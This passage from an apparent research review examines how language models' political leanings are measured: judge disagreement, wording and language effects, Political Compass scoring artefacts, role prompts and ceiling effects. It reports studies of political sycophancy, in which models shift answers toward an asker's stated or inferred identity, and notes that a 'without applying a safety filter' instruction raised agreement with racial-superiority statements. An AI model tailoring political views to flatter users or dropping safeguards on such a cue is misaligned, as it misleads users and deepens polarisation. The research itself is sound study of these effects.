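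Even-handedness is harder to judge. Amayuelas and colleagues gave the same 2,419 pairs to three models, and the share graded even-handed ranged from 85.9% with Gemini 3 Flash to 97.2% with GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini therefore found about five times as many uneven pairs as GPT. Cohere's Command A gave lower refusal scores when the other judges gave higher ones, so it apparently applied the scale backwards. It also rated its own writing 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did.

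Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.28 between Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini. The two judges flagged pairs at such different rates that kappa could not have exceeded about 0.30. The published figures imply that Gemini also flagged roughly 95% of the pairs that GPT-5.4 mini flagged. The judges mostly agreed about the worst pairs but had different thresholds for flagging imbalance.

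The instructions allow either reading because the three verdicts are worded in terms of helping or declining, while the criteria refer to evidence and persuasiveness. If a model was asked for arguments against a policy and rebutted each one it listed, GPT-5.4 mini tended to count the response as help because it included the arguments, whereas Gemini counted it as worse treatment. Amayuelas and colleagues read 12 of the pairs on which the two judges disagreed in this way and sided with Gemini on 11. They did not use independent readers, and this sample could not reveal imbalances that Gemini had missed. The 14.5% is therefore best read as the result of one strict interpretation, but the concentration on gender, immigration and climate change appeared with all three judges.

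The order of the conversations could also affect the verdict. In the published instructions, the supporting request always comes first, so a judge biased toward the first conversation would find more pairs that favour the supporting side. Colin Fraser found a strong order effect when he reversed the parties in the 2023 ChatGPT test. Grading every pair in both orders would show whether order matters here. This objection doesn't apply to the refusal counts, because the researchers verified each refusal by hand. Those counts also show worse treatment of the opposing side.

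Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that their scores are right if the judges have the same political lean. Röttger and colleagues found that models from different companies took almost identical default stances on most issues. A judge that finds arguments for gender policies more convincing could mark the opposing essay as weaker even when both were equally good, and a second judge with the same lean would repeat the error. Researchers could test for this by having judges score pairs of essays, one by a real supporter and one by a real opponent, that readers from both parties had already rated as equally persuasive. The test is especially important if developers train models on even-handedness scores, because the models can learn the judge's slant.

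## Separating the effect of context from the effect of wording

A model's answers can change when researchers rephrase a question, reverse its options or ask for a paragraph instead of a letter, even though these edits add no political information. Every comparison so far attributes changes in the answers to the text added before the question. A change after adding context is weak evidence that the context had an effect unless it is larger than the changes these edits produce.

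Suppose a model favours a tax rise on a Pew question in 58 of 100 runs, and in 40 when it plays an average Republican. The role appears to reduce support by 18 points, but this is weak evidence of the role's effect if listing "lowered a lot" first, without the role, reduces support by nearly as much, from 58 to 43. Using the same wording in both conditions only partly solves the problem, because the role might change the answers by 18 points under one wording and by 2 under another. Researchers need to test many wordings, each with and without the role.

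The problem can be severe in small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* describes an experiment in which Phi-3-mini answered survey questions as members of different groups, with the answer scale flipped in half of the samples. Flipping the scale changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, order effects in surveys of people are generally modest.

### What forced choice does to an answer

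In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forced-choice questionnaires in a set of experiments. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of them forced the model to pick an option, and only three checked robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. They argued that if a model takes a side only when forced to, the side it picks is poor evidence of its default position.

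They first gave ten models the 62 statements and the four options without any instruction to choose. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked a single option. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one 75.8% of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the answers that did not fit the format. The model argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22, and refused in only 6. A forced choice therefore replaces many balanced answers with one-sided ones. It also hides cases where a model disclaims any opinion but then argues for one side.

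How researchers force a choice also affects whether some models comply. Röttger and colleagues tried four increasingly insistent instructions, the last of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both GPT-4 models almost never complied with any of them. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped complying when the threats were added.

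The next experiment changed a few words in the opening question. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its coordinates from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). A similar change moved GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Each shift is about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the political test's own 2020 chart, though this is partly because the test placed the two candidates so close together. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than its size.

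Finally, they asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. A tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements would explain this one-way pattern better than a change of political outlook would. Because of how the test words its statements, this tendency also affects the political leaning it measures. Among the reversals on social statements, 84.6% for GPT-3.5 and 69.2% for Mistral went from the authoritarian answer to the libertarian one. On economic statements, about two thirds went from left to right.

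### Averaging over many wordings

Survey researchers deal with sensitive wording by asking the same question in several ways. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, did this with 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey. They used GPT-4 to write a paraphrase and a political opposite of each statement. They paired each of the three versions with each of ten openings, one of them blank, and ran every prompt three times on 11 models, which produced 88,110 responses. Most were free text, which a classifier labelled as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

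For each side, bias is the share of answers that agree with that side's statements minus the share that disagree. The total is

total bias = (bias towards right-wing statements − bias towards left-wing statements) / 2

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The opposite versions are meant to cancel out a model's habit of agreeing. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 for both sides, so its total is 0. This works only if the two versions are real opposites, and some are not. GPT-4 turned a statement in favour of a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections into one in favour of a democratic leader held accountable by elections. Most people on the right would agree with the second statement too, so agreeing with it is little evidence of a left-wing lean.

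The instruction-trained models leaned left overall, and this pattern held across the different prompt openings. The base models averaged close to zero, but the direction in which they appeared to lean depended on the opening. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the prompt opened with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing when it opened with "Please respond to the provided statement." Using either opening alone would have suggested a clear lean.

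The questionnaire also affected the results. GPT-3.5 looked more biased on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey items. The 11 models ranked similarly but not identically on the two questionnaires (Kendall's tau was 0.71 for economic bias and 0.60 for cultural bias, where 1 means the same order). Faulborn and colleagues prefer the survey items because there is little documentation of how the Political Compass was written or tested. It also includes loaded statements and irrelevant ones, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things."

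Rewording questions cannot correct for the choice of questions. Many models sided with the left on Smartvote but with a centrist party on real referendums. Barmettler rules out the answer format as the reason, because reducing Smartvote's four-point scale to yes or no lowers overall agreement without reversing which parties a model agrees with most. Such a shift comes from what the questions ask, so averaging over their wording would not remove it.

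### Three hundred versions of each test

Debevc and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure how much each feature of a prompt matters. They tested eight models from two families, Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion). They gave each model the Political Compass Test with no role, with a centrist role and with a role for each quadrant: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left and authoritarian right. They also tested each model at three levels of numerical precision, since companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run.

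For each combination of model, precision and role, they drew 300 prompt configurations that varied eight features:

- the language (14 options)
- any introductory context, such as the test's official disclaimer
- the phrasing of the instruction
- whether the question or the options came first
- the symbols that labelled the options
- the order of the options and symbols
- the length of the role description
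- the wording of the role description.

These features allow 134,400 different prompts for each role. The 300 draws came from Latin hypercube sampling, which uses every option of each feature about equally often. Each language, for example, appeared about 21 times. The 300 draws are enough to estimate the average effect of each feature, but not how every pair of features interacts.

They read the model's probabilities for the four answers directly and calculated the expected coordinate for each configuration. They then divided the variance of the coordinate C across configurations s:

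Var(C) = average of Var(C | s) + variance of E(C | s)

The first term is answer uncertainty, which is how much the score would vary if the model took the test repeatedly with the same prompt. The second is how much the expected score varies between prompts. For example, if one wording gives an expected score of −2 and another gives −4, each with a variance of 1, both terms are 1 and the total is 2. Debevc and colleagues split the second term further into the parts that the named features explain and a residual.

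The division shows why temperature zero can be misleading. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.55, and a small rewording lowers it to 0.45. The expected score hardly changes, but the most likely answer flips. For the larger models, lowering the temperature left the total variance about the same and moved it from the first term to the second. A model that returns the same answer in every run can therefore still be very sensitive to wording.

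Language was one of the most influential features, often shifting a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The four quadrant roles usually kept their relative positions in every language, so a model playing a left-libertarian in Slovenian still landed nearer the left-libertarian corner than the opposite one. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for nine models and 24 issues. Changing the language was particularly effective among the five prompting techniques tested, although the models kept their stance on many issues whatever the prompt. That paper presents the effect as a sign that training text shapes a model's stance, while Debevc and colleagues think a mix of translation and the way models process each language is more likely. Neither explanation is well supported without several independent translations of the same questions.

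One of the introductions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a separate English experiment, where the models wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option, this instruction was associated with a more authoritarian score in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement with a statement that "our race" has superior qualities rose by 1.32 steps on the four-option scale. The instruction mentions no ideology, yet its effect in some models was as large as that of a political role.

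### Answer habits and the test's scoring

Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements of the options about equally often so that tendencies such as favouring the first option or a particular letter would cancel out.

| Arrangement | Option shown first | Option labelled A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Answers reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Letters reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
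| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first option, or always picks A, strongly disagrees in two arrangements and strongly agrees in the other two, so its average score is (0, 0). Debevc and colleagues calculate that always picking the first option in the original arrangement alone gives a score of about (0.0, +4.36). A researcher who used only that arrangement would report that the model was economically neutral and strongly authoritarian, even if it had ignored every statement.

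The artefact comes from the test's scoring formula, which they reconstructed by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. Eighteen statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one, about restricting "predator multinationals", affects neither. Agreement is the left-wing answer on nine economic statements and the right-wing answer on the other nine, so giving the same answer to every statement cancels out on the economic coordinate. Agreement moves the social coordinate in one direction on 31 statements and in the other on 12, which leaves 19 unmatched. Moving from one end of the answer scale to the other changes the social coordinate by 0.47 points per statement on average, or about 0.235 either side of the middle. The 19 unmatched statements would therefore shift it by about 4.5 points (19 × 0.235), close to the reported 4.36.

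The sign of the artefact is puzzling. Debevc and colleagues identify the first option as "strongly disagree", but agreeing is the authoritarian answer to most of the social statements, such as "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children." Always strongly disagreeing should therefore produce a libertarian score of about the same size. The case for rearranging the options is equally strong whatever the sign.

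Rearranging the answer options does not remove a model's tendency to agree. A model that always chooses "strongly agree", wherever it appears, gets the same score in all four arrangements. Correcting for this tendency requires reversed statements, as in the method of Faulborn and colleagues.

The formula also makes the economic score noisier than the social score. The economic score uses fewer statements, so each one counts for more. Moving an answer from one end of the scale to the other changes the score by 1.11 points on average. Random guessing would give economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with about 1.2 for social scores. A single economic score of −1.5 is therefore well within the range of guessing, but ten in a row would not be.

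### Why a score near zero may mean guessing

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre of the compass in every role. To find out whether it was moderate or answering at random, Debevc and colleagues counted how often its most likely answer to individual statements pointed in a given direction. When the model had no role, they used the left-libertarian direction that earlier studies had reported. Random answers would point in the chosen direction half of the time.

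Gemma 3 1B scored 0.50 on both axes, which is chance. 79% of its economic answers were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", but these strong answers pointed in both directions equally often and cancelled out. The score stayed at 0.50 under every role, so the roles had no detectable effect on the direction of its answers. Gemma 3 27B leaned consistently, scoring 0.71 on economic statements and 0.70 on social ones.

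This complicates comparisons between small and large models. A larger model that scores further from zero may be more partisan, or it may just respond to the statements more consistently. Similarly, a prompt that appears to make a model more neutral may just be confusing, which could also push the score towards zero.

### How far roles move a model to each side

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas* (Bernardelle, Fröhling et al., 2024) reported that models' political positions shift further when a character description is labelled right-wing authoritarian than when it is labelled left-wing libertarian. The researchers had four small models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented characters, such as a retired athlete or a historian, first with the plain description and then with one of the two labels added.

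In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and added three models with at least 70 billion parameters. They also reworded the instruction in three ways and measured how far the average score moved, so the effects of role and wording can be compared in the same units. In the table, negative numbers are shifts towards the left or the libertarian end. The rewording columns give the average size of the shift, regardless of direction, for a subset of 20,000 characters without political labels.

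| Model | Economic: rewording | Economic: left-libertarian label | Economic: right-authoritarian label | Social: rewording | Social: left-libertarian label | Social: right-authoritarian label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | +0.68 | +1.42 | 1.51 | −1.25 | +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | −0.74 | +4.52 | 0.20 | −0.95 | +3.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | +2.83 | +1.59 | 0.21 | −0.40 | +1.36 |
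| Zephyr 7B | 0.40 | +1.12 | +1.82 | 0.59 | −1.09 | +1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | −1.02 | +4.67 | 0.54 | −1.90 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | −0.90 | +5.20 | 0.62 | −1.89 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.11 | −1.77 | +5.55 | 0.31 | −2.35 | +6.88 |

For the three large models, the right-authoritarian label had at least 11 times the effect of rewording, so wording cannot explain that effect. The left-libertarian label had a smaller effect, but still at least twice that of rewording. The results for the small models are less clear. Rewording moved Mistral's social score by 1.51 points, while the left-libertarian label moved it by 1.25. Three of the four small models moved to the right economically when given a left-wing label.

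The two studies also disagree about the small models. In 2024 the left-libertarian label moved Mistral 2.18 points and Zephyr 1.99 points to the left economically, further than the right-authoritarian label moved either model to the right. In 2025 the left-libertarian label moved both models to the right. The later study changed "left libertarian" to "left leaning libertarian", tidied the character descriptions and used software that allowed only the four answers. At least one of these minor changes probably reversed the effect of the role. Testing a single wording is therefore not enough to establish even which direction a role moves a small model.

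In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with a different questionnaire. They used 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, and measured how much a model's answers differed between left-wing and right-wing context. Roles in the system prompt, such as a political consultant "taking a left position", had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1. Gemma 2 2B and two small versions of GPT-5 were exceptions. Sample answers to other political questions had a larger effect, which grew as the number of samples rose from one to nine.

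Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the answer against freedom. If the samples had conveyed a political outlook, the models should have switched their answers from yes to no, or from no to yes. Most instead shifted in the opposite direction from the expected one, and by more than before. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the models may have met similar questionnaires in training. A simpler possibility is that the added context changed how readily the models answered "yes", whatever the question. Gemma and the GPT-5 models kept shifting in the expected direction, so their earlier results are more credible.

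In a final experiment that mixed both kinds of question, nine sample answers had almost no effect on Llama 3.3 70B in English. Yet the right-authoritarian label in Bernardelle and colleagues' study had moved the same model by 5 to 7 points on the Political Compass. How far a model can be steered therefore depends on the type of context and the questionnaire as well as on the model. Bianchi and colleagues compare left-wing context directly with right-wing context, so their results cannot show whether a model moved further from its default in one direction than in the other.

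### The ceiling effect

Models may shift further to the right than to the left simply because they start on the left. A model that already strongly agrees that corporations need regulation cannot agree more when it plays a socialist, but it can move three steps when it plays a free-marketeer. This ceiling effect can occur on individual statements even when the overall score is far from the end of the scale. Qwen3 14B, for example, chose one of the two outermost options on 74% of economic statements before it was assigned a role.

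A model's starting score can greatly affect how its shifts to the left and right compare. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 with no role, +6.94 in a laissez-faire role and −7.42 in a Marxist one. It moved 9.67 points to the right and only 4.69 to the left. But the scale ends at −10 and +10, so the model had 12.73 points of room on the right and only 7.27 on the left. It covered 76% of the available distance to the right and 65% to the left, which is a much smaller difference.

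The end points are even more similar. If a model starts at b and reaches R in the right-wing role and L in the left-wing one, the difference between the two shifts is

(R − b) − (b − L) = R + L − 2b

For Gemma 3 12B, R + L is −0.48 and −2b is +5.46, which add up to the observed difference of 4.98. The whole asymmetry comes from the starting lean, which the calculation counts twice. The model's Marxist was slightly further from the centre than its free-marketeer.

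The same explanation could cover much of what Bernardelle and colleagues found in the three large models. If both labels moved a model to points equally far from the centre, a starting score between 1.8 and 2.6 points on the left or libertarian side would produce the differences in the table. Such scores are plausible because all the models' average starting positions were on that side. The larger rightward shifts are therefore not good evidence that these models portray the right more readily, or that their training suppresses left-wing portrayals. The same problem affects comparisons of how far models adapt to conservative and liberal askers. Reporting the end points as well as the shifts would let readers see the problem.

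A ceiling can make a shift smaller but cannot reverse it, so it does not explain why Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.83 points to the right under a left-libertarian label. Nor does it explain why Mistral and Zephyr moved further left than right in the 2024 study. Those results are more likely to reflect the wording or a failure to follow the label.

### The authoritarian left

Debevc and colleagues found it especially hard to get models to play an authoritarian left-winger. When given this role, the seven models with more than 1 billion parameters gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic statements but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones, just below chance. They describe this as a failure to move most models in the requested social direction.

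The baseline for that claim should be the models' answers without a role, not chance, because those answers already differed from chance. The next table makes this comparison for each role, using the same seven models. Each figure is the share of statements answered in the role's direction, averaged from the published results.

| Role | Economic: no role → role | Social: no role → role |
|---|---|---|
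| Libertarian left | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.79 |
| Libertarian right | 0.38 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.62 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.48 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.38 → 0.62 | 0.37 → 0.67 |

Without a role, the models gave authoritarian answers to 0.37 of the social statements. The authoritarian-left role raised this share by 0.11 on average, with an increase in all seven models. The authoritarian-right role raised it by 0.30, nearly three times as much. A ceiling effect cannot explain this difference, because the statements and the starting share were the same for both roles.

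The libertarian-right role also left the social answers where they were. In both cases, the economic half of the role seems to have influenced the social answers, with "left" pushing them towards libertarian answers and "right" towards authoritarian ones. This makes it less likely that safety training specifically blocks the authoritarian left. Refusals are not the cause either, since a search for refusal phrases in the free-text experiment matched only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left explanations on social statements.

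Some of the apparent failures may be reasonable portrayals. When Gemma 3 27B played an authoritarian left-winger, it rejected the statement about racial superiority on the grounds of socialist equality. The Political Compass scores that answer as libertarian because its social axis combines obedience to the state with views on race, religion and sex. A communist official could favour one-party rule and still disagree that "You cannot be moral without being religious." Scoring the statements about state power separately from those about race, religion and sex would show how much of the 0.48 comes from the models and how much from the questionnaire.

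## Telling the model who is asking

Bernardelle et al. and Debevc et al. used political labels to tell a model what role to play. A cue about the asker, such as "I am a conservative", only describes the user, so if the model's answers become more conservative, the reason may be sycophancy.

Perez and colleagues (2022) were among the first to test language models for this tendency, and warned that it could create echo chambers and worsen political polarisation. According to the review of earlier work in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), sycophancy increased with model size and training to follow instructions, including on political questions where the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative. Training on human ratings is a plausible cause, since people tend to prefer answers they agree with. Sycophancy is easy to recognise on a factual question, because the model abandons a correct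 answer when the user disputes it. A question about the right level of tax has no correct answer, so researchers have to ask it as different users and compare the answers.

### "I am" and "You are"

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) compared an asker cue with a role prompt. It used 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, an official German website that matches voters with parties, and had ChatGPT-3.5 agree, disagree or stay neutral. It then repeated the test for six parliamentary leaders, adding each leader's details to the prompt. The asker cue began "Hello, I am [name]" and gave the leader's party, gender, year of birth and education. The role prompt gave the same details after "You are [name]". The table shows how closely the model's answers agreed with the official positions of each leader's party, where 100% is complete agreement.

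| Leader's party | No context | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| CDU/CSU (conservatives) | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% |

On average, "I am" raised agreement with the leader's party by 8.9 points and "You are" raised it by 8.6. Batzner and colleagues had expected the role prompt, "You are", to have the larger effect. They concluded that "personalization" described the changes better than sycophancy did.

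The averages may be nearly identical because ChatGPT-3.5 adapted to its users as much as to its roles, or because it confused the two and played whichever politician the prompt named. The prompt made that confusion easy because, after the introduction, it told the model to answer every statement with one of three words without specifying whose opinion to give.

### One sentence before the question

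Törnberg and Schimmel tested how an asker cue affects newer models' answers to the questionnaires researchers use to measure slant. In April 2026 they gave six models the Political Compass Test, Pew's typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. With no added context, all six leaned left on all three questionnaires.

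Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the first two questionnaires and the 500 panel questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. They asked each question once on its own and once after each of five sentences about the asker. Together the two stages produced 30,990 responses. For the panel questions, they used the Wasserstein distance to test whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

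| Sentence before the question | Share of the 500 questions closer to Democrats, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "I'm an AI audit researcher from a university…" | Within 5 points of the same model's share with no sentence |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question." | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." | 14–43% |

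When told that a conservative Republican was asking, every model gave answers closer to Republicans' on most questions. Their Political Compass scores also moved right. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 went from about −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50.

The academic auditor cue served as a control for the effect of adding any opening sentence at all. It changed each model's share by no more than five points and in no consistent direction, so most of the other cues' effect must come from their political content.

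The other two sentences described the asker as a researcher at a think tank, either the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation. These moved the answers in the same directions as the party cues, but by less.

### Whether the models moved further for conservatives

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models' answers moved 8.0 times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance to Republicans' answers fell by 0.081 with the conservative asker, and the average distance to Democrats' answers fell by 0.010 with the progressive asker.

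The ratio is unstable because the leftward shift it divides by is only 0.010. If both shifts are measured by the distance from Democrats, they are 0.148 and 0.010, a ratio of about 15. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs instead of using one, the leftward shift was 0.000, so the ratio can't be calculated.

The ratio is much smaller when measured by the share of questions answered closer to Democrats. The conservative cue lowered that share by 28 to 62 points, and the progressive cue raised it by 10 to 17. At the midpoints of those ranges, 45 and 13.5, the rightward shift was about 3.3 times the leftward one.

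Even this ratio exaggerates the difference, because the models already leaned left by default. From the middle of the default range, 73.5%, the share could rise by at most 26.5 points but could fall by 73.5. The shift to the left was 13.5 points, about half of the possible increase, and the shift to the right was 45 points, about three fifths of the possible decrease. The same ceiling effect complicated the comparison of left-wing and right-wing roles.

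The resulting answers, however, matched a progressive asker's side somewhat more reliably than a conservative asker's. With a progressive asker, 85% to 93% of the answers were closer to Democrats, while with a conservative asker, 57% to 86% were closer to Republicans.

The distance measure also conceals leftward movement because a model's distance from Democrats cannot fall to zero. Törnberg and Schimmel scored one answer letter per question, and one letter cannot exactly match a group whose members disagree. On the 30 most partisan questions, all six models were between 0.17 and 0.22 from Democrats when a progressive was asking. GPT-5 was already at 0.17 with no cue, and the progressive cue moved it slightly further away. A model that moves from "favor" to "strongly favor" can take the Democrats' side more firmly without getting closer to their average answer.

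The shifts are more equal when a model has more room to move in both directions. In Batzner and colleagues' test, "I am" raised agreement by an average of 8.2 points for the three parties on the left and 9.6 for the three on the right. This result does not support a general rule that models adapt far more to conservatives, although ChatGPT-3.5 is a much older model and the German measure is different.

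Törnberg and Schimmel also think a ceiling is the natural explanation for the difference between the two shifts. To test this against the possibility that training has made models resist conservative cues, they correlate each model's default lean with the size of its shift. Models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker (a correlation of +0.80) and less far left for the progressive one (−0.79). Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model with firm left-wing views should have moved less for the conservative.

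These correlations are consistent with a ceiling, and the large rightward shifts already make resistance to conservative cues unlikely. But the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With six models, the 95% confidence interval for +0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The default lean is also part of both variables being correlated, because a model's shift is its final position minus its starting position. If all six models had given identical answers to the conservative, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest, and the correlation would have been exactly +1 whatever the reason for the shift.

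### Whether the cue is really a role instruction

"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is ambiguous. Grammatically, the first four words describe the asker. But many prompts use "As a…" to assign a role, so a model could take this one as a request for a conservative Republican's view. Its conservative answers would then come from misreading the task and be little evidence of sycophancy.

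Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the effect probably comes from instruction-following, but they give two reasons to doubt that all of it does. One is the correlation of +0.80. They argue that if the cue worked as an instruction, the models with the most consistently left-wing answers should have shifted less. But a model that plays a conservative on request gives conservative answers wherever it started, so role-playing would also make the models that began furthest left move furthest. The correlation therefore cannot distinguish role-playing from accommodation.

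Their other reply is a follow-up test on the 30 most partisan questions, in which each model had to name the option that "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving its own answer. For each question, Törnberg and Schimmel labelled as Democratic the option that Democrats picked more often than Republicans by the widest margin. The models named the Democratic option 87% of the time when a progressive was asking and 19% of the time when a conservative was. This shows that the models could use the sentence as information about the asker, but not whether they did so in the main experiment, where nobody had told them to think about what the asker wanted.

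The think-tank cues are better evidence. "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes" is hard to read as a request to answer as a conservative, but it moved the answers to the right. Its effect was smaller than the explicit Republican cue's, perhaps because role-playing inflated the Republican result or because a think-tank affiliation is a weaker signal of the asker's politics.

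Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two tasks more clearly. They had 13 models write an opinion of up to 200 words on an invented news item that contained evidence for both sides. In the system prompt, they told the models that the analysis was for a user "whose background is provided below" and described the user as belonging to one of nine groups from Pew's political typology, such as Committed Conservatives. A panel of three models, including two of the 13, rated each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

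All 13 models shifted towards the position they associated with the user's group. The gap between the shifts for right-wing and left-wing users ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. The effect therefore appears even when the prompt labels the political description as the user's.

Fu and colleagues also assigned political roles to five of the models while varying the information about the user. The role strongly influenced where the responses fell on the scale, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user information moved them. The two effects largely added up, whereas an explicit role should have displaced the effect of the user's background if the models had been treating that background as a role. This is good evidence that models treat the two as different kinds of information.

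These results may have an innocent explanation. A system prompt that gives the user's background before requesting an analysis can reasonably be read as a request to tailor the analysis, and the prompt also told the models not to mention the user's group. The exact sizes of the shifts are also uncertain, because when people rated 100 of the responses to users who had given both an identity and an opinion, their ratings correlated at only 0.63 with the judges' average.

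### An identity and an opinion have different effects

Fu and colleagues also tested a condition in which the user argued for one side without revealing any identity. Most models moved towards the stated opinion, but those that moved most had generally reacted less to an identity, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 10.3 points between right-wing and left-wing opinions and only 4.6 between right-wing and left-wing identities. Kimi K2.5, the most sensitive to identity, moved away from the opinions users expressed, so it would have appeared resistant in a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions.

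When the user supplied both an identity and an argument, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate ones, and for some models the identity had the larger effect. When a Committed Conservative argued for the left-wing side, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved to the right by 6.9 and 6.8 points. The judges agreed less with each other in this condition, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the direction is striking because the answers moved toward a stereotype of the user's group and away from what the user had written.

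Slant caused by an identity may also be harder for a reader to notice than slant caused by a stated opinion. The judges marked 18% of responses as treating one position as the only defensible one when the prompt gave no information about the user, 30% when it gave only an identity, and 38% when the user had stated an opinion. They marked 9%, 20% and 28% of responses in the same three cases as omitting one side's facts. A user who has not stated a view also has less reason to suspect that the response was tailored to agree with him.

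### Who the model thinks is asking a bare question

Törnberg and Schimmel's most ambitious claim is about prompts that don't identify the asker. They argue that a questionnaire item by itself implies an asker, probably an academic researcher, and that models give left-leaning answers partly because they tailor them to what this person would presumably want. If so, an audit of political bias partly measures how the model adapts its answers to the auditor it infers.

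Several of their results fit this account. When asked to describe the person behind a bare question, the models named a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of 353 descriptions, and 91% of the descriptions cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time if the prompt contained no cue. The 75% is much closer to the figure for a progressive asker (87%) than for a conservative one (19%). The academic-auditor control also fits, because telling the models that an academic is asking should change nothing if they already assume it.

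But a model with a fixed left lean would also give the academic auditor its usual answers, because the sentence introducing the auditor doesn't indicate the asker's politics. The control rules out a general reaction to opening sentences, but it fits both accounts of the default lean equally well.

The 75% is hard to interpret because the wording of the test can itself affect the result. Asking what someone "wants to hear" implies that they want a particular answer, which an ordinary survey question does not. A model that treats one answer as correct may also name it as the answer the asker wants, so the model's own lean could be causing its guess about the asker. The models gave their guess and their own answer in the same reply, which makes it harder to tell which influenced the other. It would help to know how often the Democratic option was also the most popular one among the public, since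 a model might name the popular answer without assuming the asker is left-wing.

The models' descriptions of the asker also don't match their predictions of which answers the asker wanted. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they rated the default asker 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle. It is unclear why they predicted that such a centrist asker would want the Democratic answer three times out of four.

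In a smaller but more direct test of this explanation, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models the 30 most partisan questions on behalf of three people with no stated politics. If the lean came from the models answering as if to an academic auditor, replacing the auditor with an ordinary American should have removed much of it. The table gives the average distance from Democrats' answers, so a higher number means the models' answers were less like Democrats'.

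| Asker | Distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 0.188 |
| Student doing civics homework | 0.248 |
| None stated | 0.255 |
| Retiree filling in a postal survey | 0.288 |
| Ordinary American answering a survey | 0.290 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.724 |

Describing the asker as an ordinary American moved the answers by 0.035 on average, about a sixth of the way from the default to 0.456, the midpoint between the answers for the two partisan askers. Most of the change came from GPT-5, whose distance rose from 0.172 to 0.315. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved by 0.066, and the other four models moved by no more than 0.025 in either direction.

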